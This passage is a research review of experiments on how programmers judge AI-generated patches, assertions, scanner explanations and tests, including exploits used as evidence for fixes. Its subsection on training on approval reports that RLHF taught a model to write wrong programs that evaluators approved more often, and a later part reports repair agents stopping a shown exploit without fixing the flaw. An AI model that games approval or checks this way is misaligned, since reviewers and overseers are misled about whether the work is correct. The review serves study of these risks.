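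Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, gave 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals, ten functions, each with a description and a generated assertion. Half the assertions were wrong, meaning they would raise an error on some correct result. Some assertions had no comment, some had a comment that restated the assertion exactly, and the rest had comments that were incomplete or deliberately false.

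Participants accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the wrong ones, and they were about equally confident in their judgements of both kinds. They could tell the two apart a little (d′ ≈ 0.62) and leaned towards accepting (c ≈ −0.33).

Comments did not significantly improve people's accuracy, even when the comments were exact, and this held for both correct and wrong assertions. People took about 115 seconds per item with exact comments, compared with 94 without comments. They were right 54% of the time with incomplete comments and 63% without any. That difference could be due to chance, but people were significantly less accurate with incomplete comments than with exact ones. Incomplete comments also significantly raised their confidence, from 3.99 to 4.25 out of 5.

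One of the functions shows why an exact comment can fail to help. It returns the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. The wrong assertion was:

```python
assert ret == sorted([value for value in l1
                      if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])
```

For the lists `[1, 1, 2]` and `[1, 4]`, the function correctly returns `[1]`. The assertion keeps duplicates from the first list, so it compares this result with `[1, 1]` and raises an error. Only 10% of participants noticed that this assertion was wrong, while 92% recognised the correct one for the same function. An accurate comment on the wrong assertion would describe in English what the code checks, but the reader would still have to think of a list with a repeated element, just as the reviewer of the prefix patch has to think of a neighbouring folder.

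Another ten programmers talked through their reasoning on five assertions each, all with exact comments. In 18 of the 29 cases where they judged an assertion to be wrong, they had worked through an input on which it failed. They were wrong in seven of the 12 cases where they relied partly on intuition. They mostly found the failing input after something had made them suspicious, so a comment would be most useful if it raised the suspicion or supplied the input.

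The functions are short, and the wrong assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the figures may not apply to patches by newer models. But with roughly 360 judgments of wrong assertions, the study could detect a large benefit from comments far more reliably than the AutoSD study could, and it found none.

### Explaining a scanner's alert

Before patching, users of security tools must decide whether an alert is real. *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with SAFE, the plugin that explains scanner alerts inside a Java programming environment.

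In the first, 20 students and professionals looked at screenshots of alerts about five kinds of injection flaw and decided whether each flaw was real. They judged some alerts with an early prototype, in which GPT-4 wrote the explanation, and others with Qodana, a commercial scanner plugin that comes with its own descriptions. Johnson and colleagues hypothesized that GPT-4's explanations would make people faster and more accurate, and that people would rate them higher.

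Only the third held up. Participants gave the prototype's explanations 4.24 out of 6 on average, against 3.45 for Qodana's, and 13 of the 20 preferred the prototype. Accuracy depended mostly on which tool a person had used first:

| Group | Accuracy with GPT-4's explanations | Accuracy with Qodana |
|---|---|---|
| Ten people who began with the prototype | 52% | 56% |
| Ten people who began with Qodana | 30% | 24% |

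Averaged over both groups, people were right 41% of the time with the prototype and 40% with Qodana. Guessing whether an alert was real would have been more accurate. Accuracy may have been low partly because participants saw only screenshots and couldn't open the rest of the code. The result still shows how much preference and accuracy can differ. Participants most wanted more detail on how to fix the flaw.

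Next, 19 people from industry and research tried a later version on real alerts in a workshop. They found it more understandable than the scanner's own output but still too long. They wanted a short summary at the top, examples from their own code instead of generic ones, and a clear link between the text and the path of the unsafe data. Several were more troubled by the number of alerts than by their wording. The most experienced survey respondent rated the plugin rather not useful, because people often lack the motivation to start on a thousand alerts, but also gave it the highest trust rating, because people trust the underlying scanner.

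The redesigned SAFE starts with a one-sentence summary, followed by short sections on what the flaw is, why it matters, where it is and how to fix it. Readers can open a longer explanation, and the scanner's original message is always visible. Each step in the unsafe data's path links to its line of code. An agent now writes the text, and it must look up the scanner's rule and read the code first. It is not allowed to edit the code or decide whether the alert is real.

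Johnson and colleagues compared the old and new versions with 24 participants and ten alerts, five of them false, from an unpublished Java application. Everyone used both versions, each on a different set of five alerts, for 15 minutes. The experiment compares two kinds of explanation and has no condition without one.

| Measure | Old version | New version | Probability of such a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
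| Alerts judged correctly | 46% | 53% | 0.59 |
| Time per alert | 5.1 minutes | 4.7 minutes | 0.21 |
| Correct proposals for fixing real flaws | 19% | 41% | 0.07 |
| Usability score, out of 100 | 77.3 | 85.0 | 0.01 |

The time limit was too short, and participants reached only 124 of the 240 possible decisions, so Johnson and colleagues treat the accuracy result as uninformative. The most interesting result is the better proposals, but the abstract overstates the evidence for them. It reports that the odds of a correct fix were 2.6 times higher. The statistical model actually estimated the odds of a better grade on a four-level scale, and the 95% interval runs from 0.93 to 7.09, which includes 1, or no effect.

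Trust in the tool's assessment barely changed, although the new version was designed partly to raise it. In interviews, participants said that links to the code helped them find and understand a flaw, but that their confidence in the assessment came from reading the code themselves. If so, the links made checking easier without making people more inclined to believe the tool, as a good explanation should. The accuracy figures are too noisy to confirm this.

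Judging an alert is a different task from judging a fix, because someone can correctly decide that the download function has a path traversal flaw and then merge the prefix patch, which leaves part of it open. Proposing a fix is closer to reviewing one, but participants in this experiment were graded on whether they proposed the right kind of fix. For path traversal, that meant resolving the path and checking that it stays inside the allowed folder. The prefix patch uses this approach but leaves out one separator, so a participant could have earned full marks and still missed the error.

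### The results side by side

Two further experiments with patches did not measure how often people accept wrong ones. *Would you fix this code for me?* (Alarcon, Walter and colleagues, 2020) compared repairs by people and by automated tools, with and without comments at the top of the code. It measured how much participants trusted the repairs and whether they would reuse them.

*Show Me Why It's Correct* (Wang and Fang, 2025) replaced prose with runtime values. Its tool, iFix, runs several candidate patches for the same bug and lines up the values of the relevant variables, so that programmers can see where the patches behave differently. For `page_count`, it might show that one patch gives two pages for 20 items and another gives three. With iFix, 28 participants finished their tasks 36% faster than by inspecting the patches by hand, and 33% faster than with an earlier tool for filtering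 patches. Their confidence rose by 50% and 20% respectively. These results don't show whether participants picked better patches, and the programmers in the assertion study were confident even when they were wrong.

| Study | People and material | Share of wrong items | Effect on correct items | Effect on wrong items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues, log or no log | 20 people, 12 patches | 4 of 12 | Real bugs: accuracy rose on three patches and fell on one. Planted faults: no separate figures | Real bugs: accuracy rose on both patches. Planted faults: probably fell on one |
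| Wang and Fang, runtime values or other tools | 28 people, choosing among patches | Not given | No separate figure, only time and confidence | No separate figure |
| Gao and colleagues, three levels of explanation | 34 people, 9 pull requests | The project rejected 5 of 9, but the advice was never wrong | Agreement with right advice rose from 67% to 89% with comments and 77% with the fullest version | Not tested, as there was no wrong advice |
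| Kaufman and Murali, comment or no comment | 86 people, 52 assertions | Half | No significant effect. Overall, people recognised 74% | No significant effect. Overall, people recognised 49% |
| Johnson and colleagues, GPT-4 or Qodana | 20 people, alerts of five kinds | Not given | No separate figure. Overall accuracy 41% and 40% | No separate figure |
| Johnson and colleagues, old or new SAFE | 24 people, 10 alerts | 5 of 10 alerts false | No separate figure. Overall accuracy 46% and 53% | No separate figure |

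No study in the table reports how often people accepted correct and wrong patches, both with and without an explanation. Kang and colleagues come closest, but for some patches they report only the direction of the effect. Kaufman and Murali separate correct from wrong items, but they tested assertions rather than patches. The other experiments either included no wrong advice or combined accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice into one score.

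Part of the difficulty is the number of people such a study needs. A standard formula estimates how many judgments of wrong patches each condition requires to detect a change from an acceptance rate p₁ to p₂, with an 80% chance of success at the usual 5% significance level:

```
n ≈ 7.84 × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²
```

In the example with 100 patches, persuasive explanations raised the acceptance of wrong patches from 30% to 50%, and helpful explanations lowered it from 30% to 20%. Detecting the increase would take about 90 judgments per condition, and detecting the decrease would take about 290. Kang and colleagues had about 20 per condition. Each of their participants judged two wrong patches, on average one with a log and one without, so a study like theirs would need about 90 people to detect the harm and 290 to detect the benefit. The real numbers would probably be higher,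 because one person's judgments tend to resemble each other and some patches are harder than others.

Surveys are easier to run than these experiments but can't replace them. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) asked 239 practitioners about reviewing pull requests written by AI. They said they gave more weight to their own reasoning than to tests or explanations before approving one. The paper notes that these are reported judgments, not observed behaviour, and calls for controlled experiments.

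*What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) proposes an experiment in which developers will review changes made by coding agents. They will see the diff alone, or with the prompt that produced it, a short rationale, or the full record of the agent's session. The researchers plan to measure the defects reviewers find, their false alarms, whether they accept changes correctly, and the time they take. Comparing the rationale with the bare diff would be the most direct test so far of how an explanation affects reviewing, provided that enough of the changes are wrong and the results for those changes are reported separately.

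## Experiments with false or persuasive accompanying text

In ordinary review, the text accompanying a patch is usually at least partly accurate, so reviewers may have good reason to rely on it. An experimenter can remove that reason by attaching a statement that has no bearing on whether the code is correct. If reviewers then accept more patches, the statement has made them more willing to accept patches without teaching them anything about the code.

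### A security label on ordinary patches

*On the acceptance by code reviewers of candidate security patches* (Papotti, Paramitha and Massacci, 2024) tested the effect of a claim about the tool that produced a patch. Eighty master's students in computer science at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam took part, and 72 submissions were valid. The students reviewed patches for seven real vulnerabilities in Java projects, including a path traversal flaw in the Spring framework. Each vulnerability came with four or five patches from different repair tools. Six of the seven tools repair bugs of any kind, and the seventh, SeqTrans, specialises in vulnerabilities. Every patch passed the available tests.

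Papotti and colleagues counted 7 of the 34 patches as correct and 17 as wrong. The other 10 were "partially correct", meaning that they closed the vulnerability but might break something else. In the first phase, the students did not know which tool was the specialist. They classified every patch and then chose one per vulnerability to adopt. This table adds up the published counts of their classifications:

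| Actual class | Patches | Students answered "wrong" | "Partially correct" | "Correct" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7 | 56% | 22% | 22% |
| Partially correct | 10 | 75% | 18% | 7% |
| Wrong | 17 | 67% | 23% | 10% |

The paper reports that, on average, 24.32% of correct patches were recognised as correct and 43.33% of wrong patches were recognised as wrong. The second figure does not match the paper's own counts, which give 67%. With either figure, wrong patches look easier to recognise, and Papotti and colleagues conclude that code review can filter out bad patches.

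The students were not very good at this, though. They answered "wrong" for most patches in every class, including more than half of the correct ones, and answering "wrong" every time would have caught all 17 wrong patches. If only the answer "correct" counts as acceptance, d′ is about 0.5 and the criterion c about 1.0, which indicates weak discrimination and a strong reluctance to accept. For one vulnerability, the correct patches removed useless code. Some students saw this, but another rejected the patches because "necessary code misses". The doctoral students whom Cambronero and colleagues recorded also tended to pass over patches that made a drastic change.

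The choice of a patch to adopt gives a different picture, because the students had to pick one even if they liked none:

| Patches on offer | Choices | Correct adopted | Partially correct adopted | Wrong adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one correct (four vulnerabilities) | 292 | 149 (51%) | 53 (18%) | 90 (31%) |
| Only partially correct and wrong (one) | 73 | – | 28 (38%) | 45 (62%) |
| Only wrong (two) | 146 | – | – | 146 (100%) |

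The counts include 73 students rather than 72, and the figure of 53 corrects an apparent misprint in the paper, where the choices for one vulnerability add up to 93. When a correct patch was available, picking at random would have produced one 36% of the time. The students did better than chance but still adopted something else in half of those cases.

### What the label changed

In the second phase, Papotti and colleagues truthfully told one group that SeqTrans was a security tool. They falsely told the other group the same about a generic tool. Both groups could then revise their choices.

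Adoption of the supposed security tool's patches rose significantly, whether or not the patches were correct. In the group told the truth, 36 switches were from one wrong patch to another, and 17 were from a correct patch to a wrong one.

Those numbers depend heavily on the patches in the study. SeqTrans had produced a correct patch for only one of the seven vulnerabilities, so anyone who followed the true claim on the other six ended up with a wrong patch. Where all five patches were wrong, participants could only switch from one wrong patch to another, and the 36 switches of that kind did little damage. The 17 switches away from correct patches are more serious. Before the claim, the two groups together had adopted correct patches from other tools 104 times. If the group that heard the true claim made about half of those choices, its members then gave up roughly one correct patch in three.

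Papotti and colleagues attribute the switches to authority bias, a tendency to believe or obey an apparent authority. They reject the idea that students used a second look to improve their answers, since so many switches improved nothing. However, no group got a second look without also hearing a claim. Asking students to reconsider right after telling them that one tool specialises in security also suggests that the specialisation should matter, and some may have switched for that reason. A maintainer who sees a tool's name on a pull request gets no such hint.

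The experiment could not show whether students responded differently to the true claim and the bogus one. Papotti and colleagues had expected equal rates of switching and tested for equivalence, defined as one rate lying between 0.8 and 1.25 times the other. The test ruled out a larger difference in one direction (p = 0.01) but not in the other (p = 0.37). The group with the bogus claim switched somewhat more often, but many students never switched, which left little data to compare.

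Better statistics would have solved only part of the problem, because reviewers have little reason to prefer a specialist tool that is right one time in seven. Testing whether people can tell a deserved reputation from an undeserved one would have required a security tool that was usually right. SeqTrans was the only suitable tool available at the time.

Students had favoured SeqTrans before anyone told them about it. They chose its patches 185 times out of 511, and 140 of those patches were wrong. Papotti and colleagues suspect that the patches resembled familiar security fixes, which would mean that the code's appearance influenced the students before the label did. The patches' position in the list may also have mattered.

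Most of the students had little relevant experience. About 58% had never looked for vulnerabilities and 77% had never done security testing, so they may have relied on the label more than a professional would. But they also had no experience with any of the tools, and a professional might trust a well-known name even more. The generic tools date from 2016 to 2019 and modify code by search or from templates, and their patches came without a written rationale. Current models produce more natural code and can justify it in writing. The students' readiness to call everything wrong may not extend to such patches, so their high rejection rate for bad patches is a poor predictor of present-day review.

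### Training on approval

A model can produce misleading claims without anyone intending it to. Many developers of language models use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training then adjusts the first model to produce outputs with higher predicted ratings. This works as intended only to the extent that raters notice mistakes. If raters approve the wrong page-count patch, `n // size + 1`, with a tidy rationale as readily as the correct patch, both receive the same reward, and training does not favour the correct one. Training favours whatever makes raters approve, including features of the code or text unrelated to correctness.

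Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens. Their programming task used a small open model, DeepSeek-Coder 7B, and problems from the APPS collection. A program counted as correct if it passed all of its problem's tests, 34 on average. In a pilot study, evaluators checked each program with only two or three simple tests of their own, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, as a stand-in for human approval. This reward correlated better with evaluators' verdicts (0.59) than true correctness did (0.49).

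Ten students with Python experience then judged programs the model had written before and after this training, without knowing which was which. They had ten minutes per program, could write and run tests, and earned more for correct verdicts.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that were mistaken | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Wrong programs that evaluators judged correct | 29.6% | 47.9% |

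After the model was trained, approval rose by 14.3 percentage points, while the share of correct programs barely changed. Carelessness does not explain the rise, because the evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Nine of the ten evaluators made more mistakes on these programs, though with so few people the result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). The trained model's wrong programs tended to pass the evaluators' own tests and were harder to read, which made the errors harder to find.

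When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for passing all the tests, it wrote more correct programs, and its incorrect programs misled people far less often. The problem was therefore largely due to what the training rewarded.

The programs came without explanations. Wen and colleagues' other task was closer to reviewing a patch with a rationale, because the model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2% after training with a reward model based on general human preferences, and from 41.0% to 65.1% after training with a reward model specific to the task.

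### A disputed result

Those larger effects are less reliable. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind the original experiments and found that the training software had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model had not seen the stories at all, so it could reward arguments only for sounding good, and the model being trained could learn little except persuasion.

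Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full stories. Accuracy rose to 72%, compared with about 50% (chance for two answers) after the original training. They did not repeat the human evaluations, and they changed several things at once. Part of the original pattern disappeared with the newer model even when the stories stayed short.

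They have milder doubts about the programming task. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read. Still, they would be "somewhat surprised" if such flaws explained most of the effect. They also accept that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead.

Wen and colleagues replied in the version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, arguing that cutting inputs is common in practice and that withholding the story imitates evaluators who have no time to check a long text. The second argument is relevant to code review, where a maintainer may read the pull request message and little of the surrounding program. But a person who skips the source could still go back and check it, which this reward model could not do.

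The programming result is therefore more useful for judging patches, but it is small and dated, and it concerns code rather than prose. The result makes it plausible that approval-based training could strengthen acceptance bias, but it does not give a rate for current repair agents.

### Labels about the author

Reviewers also see who wrote a patch. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) uses "framing effect" to mean a change in people's choices caused by presenting logically equivalent information differently. In the related halo effect, a good impression of one quality influences judgments of unrelated ones. Experimenters can test for both by showing reviewers the same code under different author labels.

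In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers in October and November 2025 review four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. For each engineer, they randomized whether the code's author appeared as a beginner (Level 1) or a Principal engineer, and whether the commit message disclosed the use of AI.

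The disclosure had no detectable effect. The average rating of the author's competence changed by 0.03 standard deviations, and the data ruled out a penalty as large as an earlier study had found. Reviewers rated the same code about 0.15 standard deviations higher under the senior label, and its author 0.18 higher, but they wrote no fewer comments under that label. The experiment did not ask them to merge or reject the code, and the published results do not show how many of the planted bugs they found under each label. Some engineers may have overlooked the disclosure, although more reviews mentioned AI when it was present (28 of 238, against 7 of 236).

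Reviewers in other studies did penalise machine involvement. *Automatic Bias Detection in Source Code Review* (2025) describes an experiment by Huang and colleagues in which reviewers rejected the same pull request more often when its stated author was a woman or a repair program than when it was a man. That experiment predates language models, and the label described a program working alone. In another study that Butler and colleagues cite, Gai and colleagues found that engineers at a Chinese technology company rated colleagues who used AI as less competent. The penalty came almost entirely from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves. At Microsoft, 97.8% of participants used AI to write code, which probably explains much of the difference in results.

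*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey, found a similar wariness about AI-generated changes that had passed their tests. For all eight types of change, respondents who were less willing to accept the AI version without further explanation outnumbered those who were more willing, by 81 to 39 for added tests and by 146 to 21 for refactoring, which restructures code without changing its behaviour. These gaps probably exaggerate the effect of authorship, because the question about AI always came second and specified an explanation from a person. The survey also measured what reviewers said they would do rather than what they did.

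In *An Eye for Trust*, Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026) tracked the gaze and recorded the decisions of 37 students as they reviewed six patches to a Java charting library. The bug report presented the author as either "Senior Developer – $100/hr" or "Developer – $40/hr", and the patch as high or low priority.

| Label | Patches accepted | Correct verdicts | Time per patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| High priority | 56% | 70% | 449 seconds |
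| Low priority | 50% | 63% | 406 seconds |
| Senior author | 54% | 68% | 429 seconds |
| Junior author | 57% | 65% | 420 seconds |

Only the difference in time between high and low priority was statistically significant. Students also rated high-priority patches as better code, but the label didn't clearly make them accept more. Urgency seems to have made them look harder, and the eye tracker showed more attention to the relevant tests. But with about 111 reviews per label, the experiment could easily have missed a real change in acceptance. Detecting a rise from 50% to 56% would take roughly 1,100 per label. The paper also contains stray passages about a different experiment, with GitHub Copilot, so its details warrant some caution.

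The results for seniority seem to conflict with those from Microsoft, perhaps because professionals are more used to job titles than students are. But the two studies also measured different things, and a label can shift a rating slightly without changing enough decisions to show up in a small experiment.

### Evidence on automation bias

Spinellis describes two kinds of mistake that reviewers can make when they trust an automated system too much. An error of commission is accepting a wrong suggestion, as the students did when they gave up a correct patch for one from the supposed specialist. An error of omission is missing a problem that the system did not flag.

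Reviewers are particularly at risk of missing problems when a machine has reviewed the patch first. One respondent to a survey in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) feared that colleagues would assume "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it". *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) summarises a controlled study that provides some behavioural evidence. Reviews from a language model redirected expert developers' attention and led them to report more low-severity problems, but the experts did not find more of the severe ones, finish sooner or feel more confident. This fits the idea that reviewers focus on whatever a list of comments mentions, but the summary does not report that the experts missed severe problems they would otherwise have found.

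Pull request authors could make the same kind of mistake with the text itself. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that they may approve a generated description or a link to a bug report without checking it. If the link is wrong, a later tool could base its summary for reviewers on the wrong bug report. The paper presents this as a risk in its own proposed design and does not measure how often it happens. It supports the warning with a finding that developers eventually keep only 52% of the AI suggestions they accept. That could mean they accept suggestions too easily, but also that they catch many mistakes later.

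Two randomised trials in industry suggest the opposite. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a tool that turns a reviewer's comment into a proposed patch. In the first trial, in October and November 2024, reviews took longer when reviewers could see these patches. The reviewers felt responsible for checking the generated code as well as the author's, instead of leaving the work to the tool. The trial was designed to detect slower reviews, and the extra time does not prove that reviewers caught more errors.

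The team then collapsed the patches in the reviewer's view, so that reviewers had to click to see them, while authors still saw them in full. This made the author of the code change the main person to judge the patch. In a second trial, reviews took no longer than they did without the tool. The team therefore regarded the collapsed view as safe, but it may have removed some of the checking along with the delay.

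Reviewers can't easily report how much such cues affect them. Only 2.6% of the students in Yabesi and colleagues' experiment named the author's experience as an important factor, yet the seniority label changed which parts of the code they looked at. In an earlier eye-tracking study that Butler and colleagues cite, every participant looked at the author's picture, but only 2% said they had. Similarly, people who saw only the model's recommendation in Gao and colleagues' experiment often followed it, but none gave agreement with the AI as a reason.

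## Tests and exploits as evidence for a fix

Reviewers can run a test, whereas they have to compare a written explanation with the code. The test's result doesn't depend on the AI tool's reputation or on how well the explanation reads. But a test always checks less than the claim that the bug is gone.

### Four kinds of evidence for the download fix

A reproducing test calls the faulty function with an input that triggers the bug. One of the download project's two tests does this by requiring an error for `../config.ini`. This test fails on the old code and passes on the patched code, so the reviewer learns that the function now refuses this request. The test does not check any other attack, and it would pass even if the server used a different function to serve visitors.

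A proof-of-concept exploit attacks the running program. Here it would send the server a request for `../config.ini` and look for the passwords in the reply. If the attack works before the patch and fails afterwards, the flaw was real, visitors could reach it, and the patch blocks this particular attack. If the patch changed the wrong function, the attack would still succeed.

Three wrong patches pass both checks because they all reject `../config.ini`. They are the prefix patch, the `../` filter and the slash patch, which rejects every name containing a slash.

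A property-based test, which checks a rule on many inputs, consists of a generator that produces the inputs, often a precondition that discards unsuitable ones, and the rule itself. For the download function, with imports left out, it could look like this:

```python
folders = ["", "2026/", "../", "../uploads_private/", "/srv/app/"]
files = ["report.pdf", "salaries.pdf", "config.ini"]

@given(sampled_from(folders), sampled_from(files))
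def test_boundary(folder, file):
    name = folder + file
    target = Path(UPLOADS, name).resolve()
    assume(target.is_file())
    if Path(UPLOADS) in target.parents:
        assert read_upload(name) == target.read_bytes()
    else:
        with raises(PermissionError):
            read_upload(name)
```

A request for a file inside the upload folder should return the file, and a request for any other file should raise an error. The prefix patch wrongly returns `../uploads_private/salaries.pdf`, and the `../` filter wrongly returns `/srv/app/config.ini`. The slash patch wrongly rejects `2026/report.pdf`, which is inside the folder. The patch with the separator handles all three requests correctly.

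The test finds these errors only because its lists include a neighbouring folder, an absolute path and a subfolder. Random strings would almost never form the neighbouring folder's name, so somebody has to think of including it. They only have to do this once, because every later patch has to pass the same test.

A formal proof is a mathematical argument, usually checked by a program, that the code obeys a rule for every possible input. For the download function, the rule could be that any file it opens is inside the upload folder. A function that refused every request would satisfy that rule, so the proof would need a second rule about the files it must serve. A proof also relies on a simplified model of the system. The patched function resolves the path before opening the file, and someone able to change the upload folder in between could replace a subfolder with a link to another part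 of the disk. If the model leaves out changes to the disk, the proof would not rule out this attack.

*SoK* (2025), a survey of vulnerability repair, lists static analysis, running tests and formal methods as the three main ways to validate security patches. *AutoCodeSherpa* notes that formal proofs require specialised mathematical knowledge, whereas a property-based test looks much like the tests programmers already write.

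| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open | Wrong download patches that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing test | The function handles one input properly | Other inputs, and whether the server uses this function | Prefix, `../` filter, slash |
| Exploit that stops working | The flaw was real, and one attack no longer works | Other attacks, and whether harmless requests still work | Prefix, `../` filter, slash |
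| Property-based test | The rule holds for every generated input | Inputs the generator never produces, and whether the rule is right | None, with the lists above |
| Formal proof | The rule holds for every input in the model | Whether the rule is right and the model matches the real system | None, if the proof includes both rules |

### What a blocked exploit leaves open

An exploit can fail for reasons unrelated to the patch, such as the server not starting. Iranmanesh and colleagues' system therefore classifies each run as reproduced, blocked or inconclusive, and gives no credit for timeouts or failed builds. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) requires the exploit to work on the original program, stop working after the patch, and work again once the patch is removed. All 23 patches in its trial passed, but the paper doesn't treat this as a measure of correctness. The three wrong download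 patches would also pass.

*PoCo* (2025), a paper on exploits for blockchain programs, explains that a correct patch has to block every route of attack, while an exploit needs only one. An exploit may also stop working by coincidence. If the patch moved `config.ini` to another folder, an exploit that requests `../config.ini` would fail, but the vulnerability would remain.

An exploit can also lead a repair agent to change the wrong part of the code. Shen and colleagues describe a flaw in mruby, a small version of the Ruby language. When a call has 15 or more arguments, mruby's compiler is supposed to pack them into an array. One check used the wrong limit, so the compiler left some calls with 15 arguments unpacked, and mruby crashed when it tried to read the array at run time. The developers corrected the limit, but an agent instead added a check where the crash occurred. This stopped the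 exploit, but other routines with the same weakness still read memory they shouldn't. If the first argument was an array, the program passed the new check and silently used the wrong arguments.

When OpenAI's Codex ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, 81% of its patches changed a function on the crash stack, the list of functions active when the program crashed. In 92 tasks, the proper fix was outside the crash stack, but the agent still patched the crash stack and stopped the exploit in 64% of them.

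Le and colleagues compared exploits with stricter evidence for a fix on 112 bugs in C, C++, Go and Rust projects. They replayed the exploit, ran the existing tests, and also ran the tests that the developers had added with their own fix.

| Model | Exploit stopped | Existing tests passed | Developers' new tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
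| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

The models perform about the same on the existing tests. About a third of the Opus 4.7 patches that stopped the exploit failed the developers' new tests. Some of those may be valid fixes that differ from the developers' fix, so probably fewer than a third were wrong.

In another comparison, Sonnet 4.0 repaired the Go bugs with and without seeing the exploit. Seeing it raised the share of patches that stopped the exploit from 69% to 95%, but the share that passed the developers' tests only from 42% to 48%. The agent mostly got better at stopping the exploit it was shown. Iranmanesh and colleagues call this the oracle-reuse problem, because the same evidence guides the patch and is then used to judge it.

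Their remedy is to attack the patched program again and require the fix to block each new exploit as well. They measured the result with attacks that neither agent had seen. A single repair attempt blocked on average 78.1% of the attacks that the official fix blocks. Giving the agent one working exploit raised this by 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. Repeatedly attacking the patch added 3.8 points more, which is unlikely to be chance. The full process cost $2.09 per vulnerability instead of $0.45. Even then, after finding one new exploit, an attacker was about as likely to find another. The success rate was 41% in the first round and 50% in the fourth, though only eight runs got that far.

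### An explanation made of conditions

AutoCodeSherpa, a research tool for Python, explains a bug with conditions that a computer can evaluate. It starts from the bug report and the faulty program and looks for three kinds of condition:

| Condition | What it describes | For the download function |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Which inputs trigger the bug | `name` leads to a file outside the upload folder |
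| Infection | What is wrong inside the program while it runs | At the `open` line, `path` points outside the upload folder |
| Output | How the bug shows itself | The function returns the file instead of raising an error |

One agent combines the input and output conditions into a property-based test and runs it on the faulty program. If some inputs fail for unrelated reasons, or don't fail at all, the agent revises the test. Other agents then search the code for suspicious functions and propose infection conditions. An infection condition must be true for every input that triggers the bug and false in unrelated tests.

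Revision raised the share of GPT-5-mini's tests that were correct from 52% to 73% on the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. Its first tests were correct in 246 of 477 cases, which in most cases meant that they failed on the faulty program and passed on the developers' fix. After revision, 318 of the remaining 433 tests were correct. The researchers conclude that developers would probably trust the conditions, since most respondents in the survey by Kochhar and colleagues considered about 75% accuracy sufficient. But that survey was about locating bugs, not judging patches.

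The researchers also used the tests to filter 396 patches by SpecRover, another repair agent. They counted a patch as correct if it passed the benchmark's tests and was equivalent to the developers' patch. By that standard, 151 were correct and 245 were wrong. The next table compares AutoCodeSherpa's tests with those written by SpecRover and by the agent OpenHands. In the last two columns, which are calculated from the published counts, a passed test counts as a decision to accept the patch. As before, d′ measures discrimination and a negative c means a leaning towards accepting patches.

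| Tests written by | Wrong patches rejected, of 245 | Correct patches rejected, of 151 | Correct among those that passed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoCodeSherpa | 105 | 19 | 48.5% | 0.97 | −0.66 |
| OpenHands | 47 | 15 | 40.7% | 0.41 | −1.08 |
| SpecRover | 29 | 4 | 40.5% | 0.75 | −1.56 |

Before filtering, 38% of the patches were correct. AutoCodeSherpa let through 272, of which 132 (49%) were correct. A reviewer would have 124 fewer patches to read but would lose 19 correct fixes. A failed test is much more informative than a passed one. Of the patches that failed, 85% were wrong, but a patch that passed was still slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

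AutoCodeSherpa and OpenHands both used GPT-5-mini, so AutoCodeSherpa's advantage probably comes from testing a general rule instead of a few examples. The comparison with SpecRover is less fair because SpecRover was evaluating its own patches, which it checks with its tests as it works. That may be why it rejected so few.

### Why 140 wrong patches passed

The researchers examined the wrong patches that had passed AutoCodeSherpa's tests. In 53 cases, the test checked only that a particular exception no longer occurred, so any patch that removed the exception passed, whatever the program did instead. In 51 cases, the bug report described the faulty behaviour but not the desired behaviour, so the test could only check that the fault was gone. In the remaining 36 (the paper also gives 38), the patch made the change requested in the report, but the developers had changed more than that.

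So only the first group shows a clear weakness in the tests. The other 87 passed because the bug report didn't contain enough information about what the developers wanted. The last 36 are wrong only by comparison with the developers' patch, and a maintainer might have accepted some of them.

AutoCodeSherpa can also turn its conditions into a written report for another repair agent. With these reports, an agent called Agentless produced plausible patches 47% of the time, up from 29% without them. The researchers read 30 cases in which it still failed and found that in almost half, the report explained how the bug arose but not how the program should behave. The conditions are derived from the faulty program, so the intended behaviour has to come from another source.

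Of the 19 correct patches that AutoCodeSherpa wrongly rejected, 15 failed because the model had written a wrong test. If the model that wrote the patch also writes the test, the two can contain the same mistake. Suppose the author of the prefix patch had written the rule in the property-based test like this:

```python
    if str(target).startswith(UPLOADS):
```

The test would then treat `uploads_private` as part of the upload folder and require the function to return `salaries.pdf`. The prefix patch would pass and the correct patch would fail, as in the nine real cases that Cai and colleagues found. A test is stronger evidence if it comes from a different source than the patch, but two models can still misread a vague bug report in the same way.

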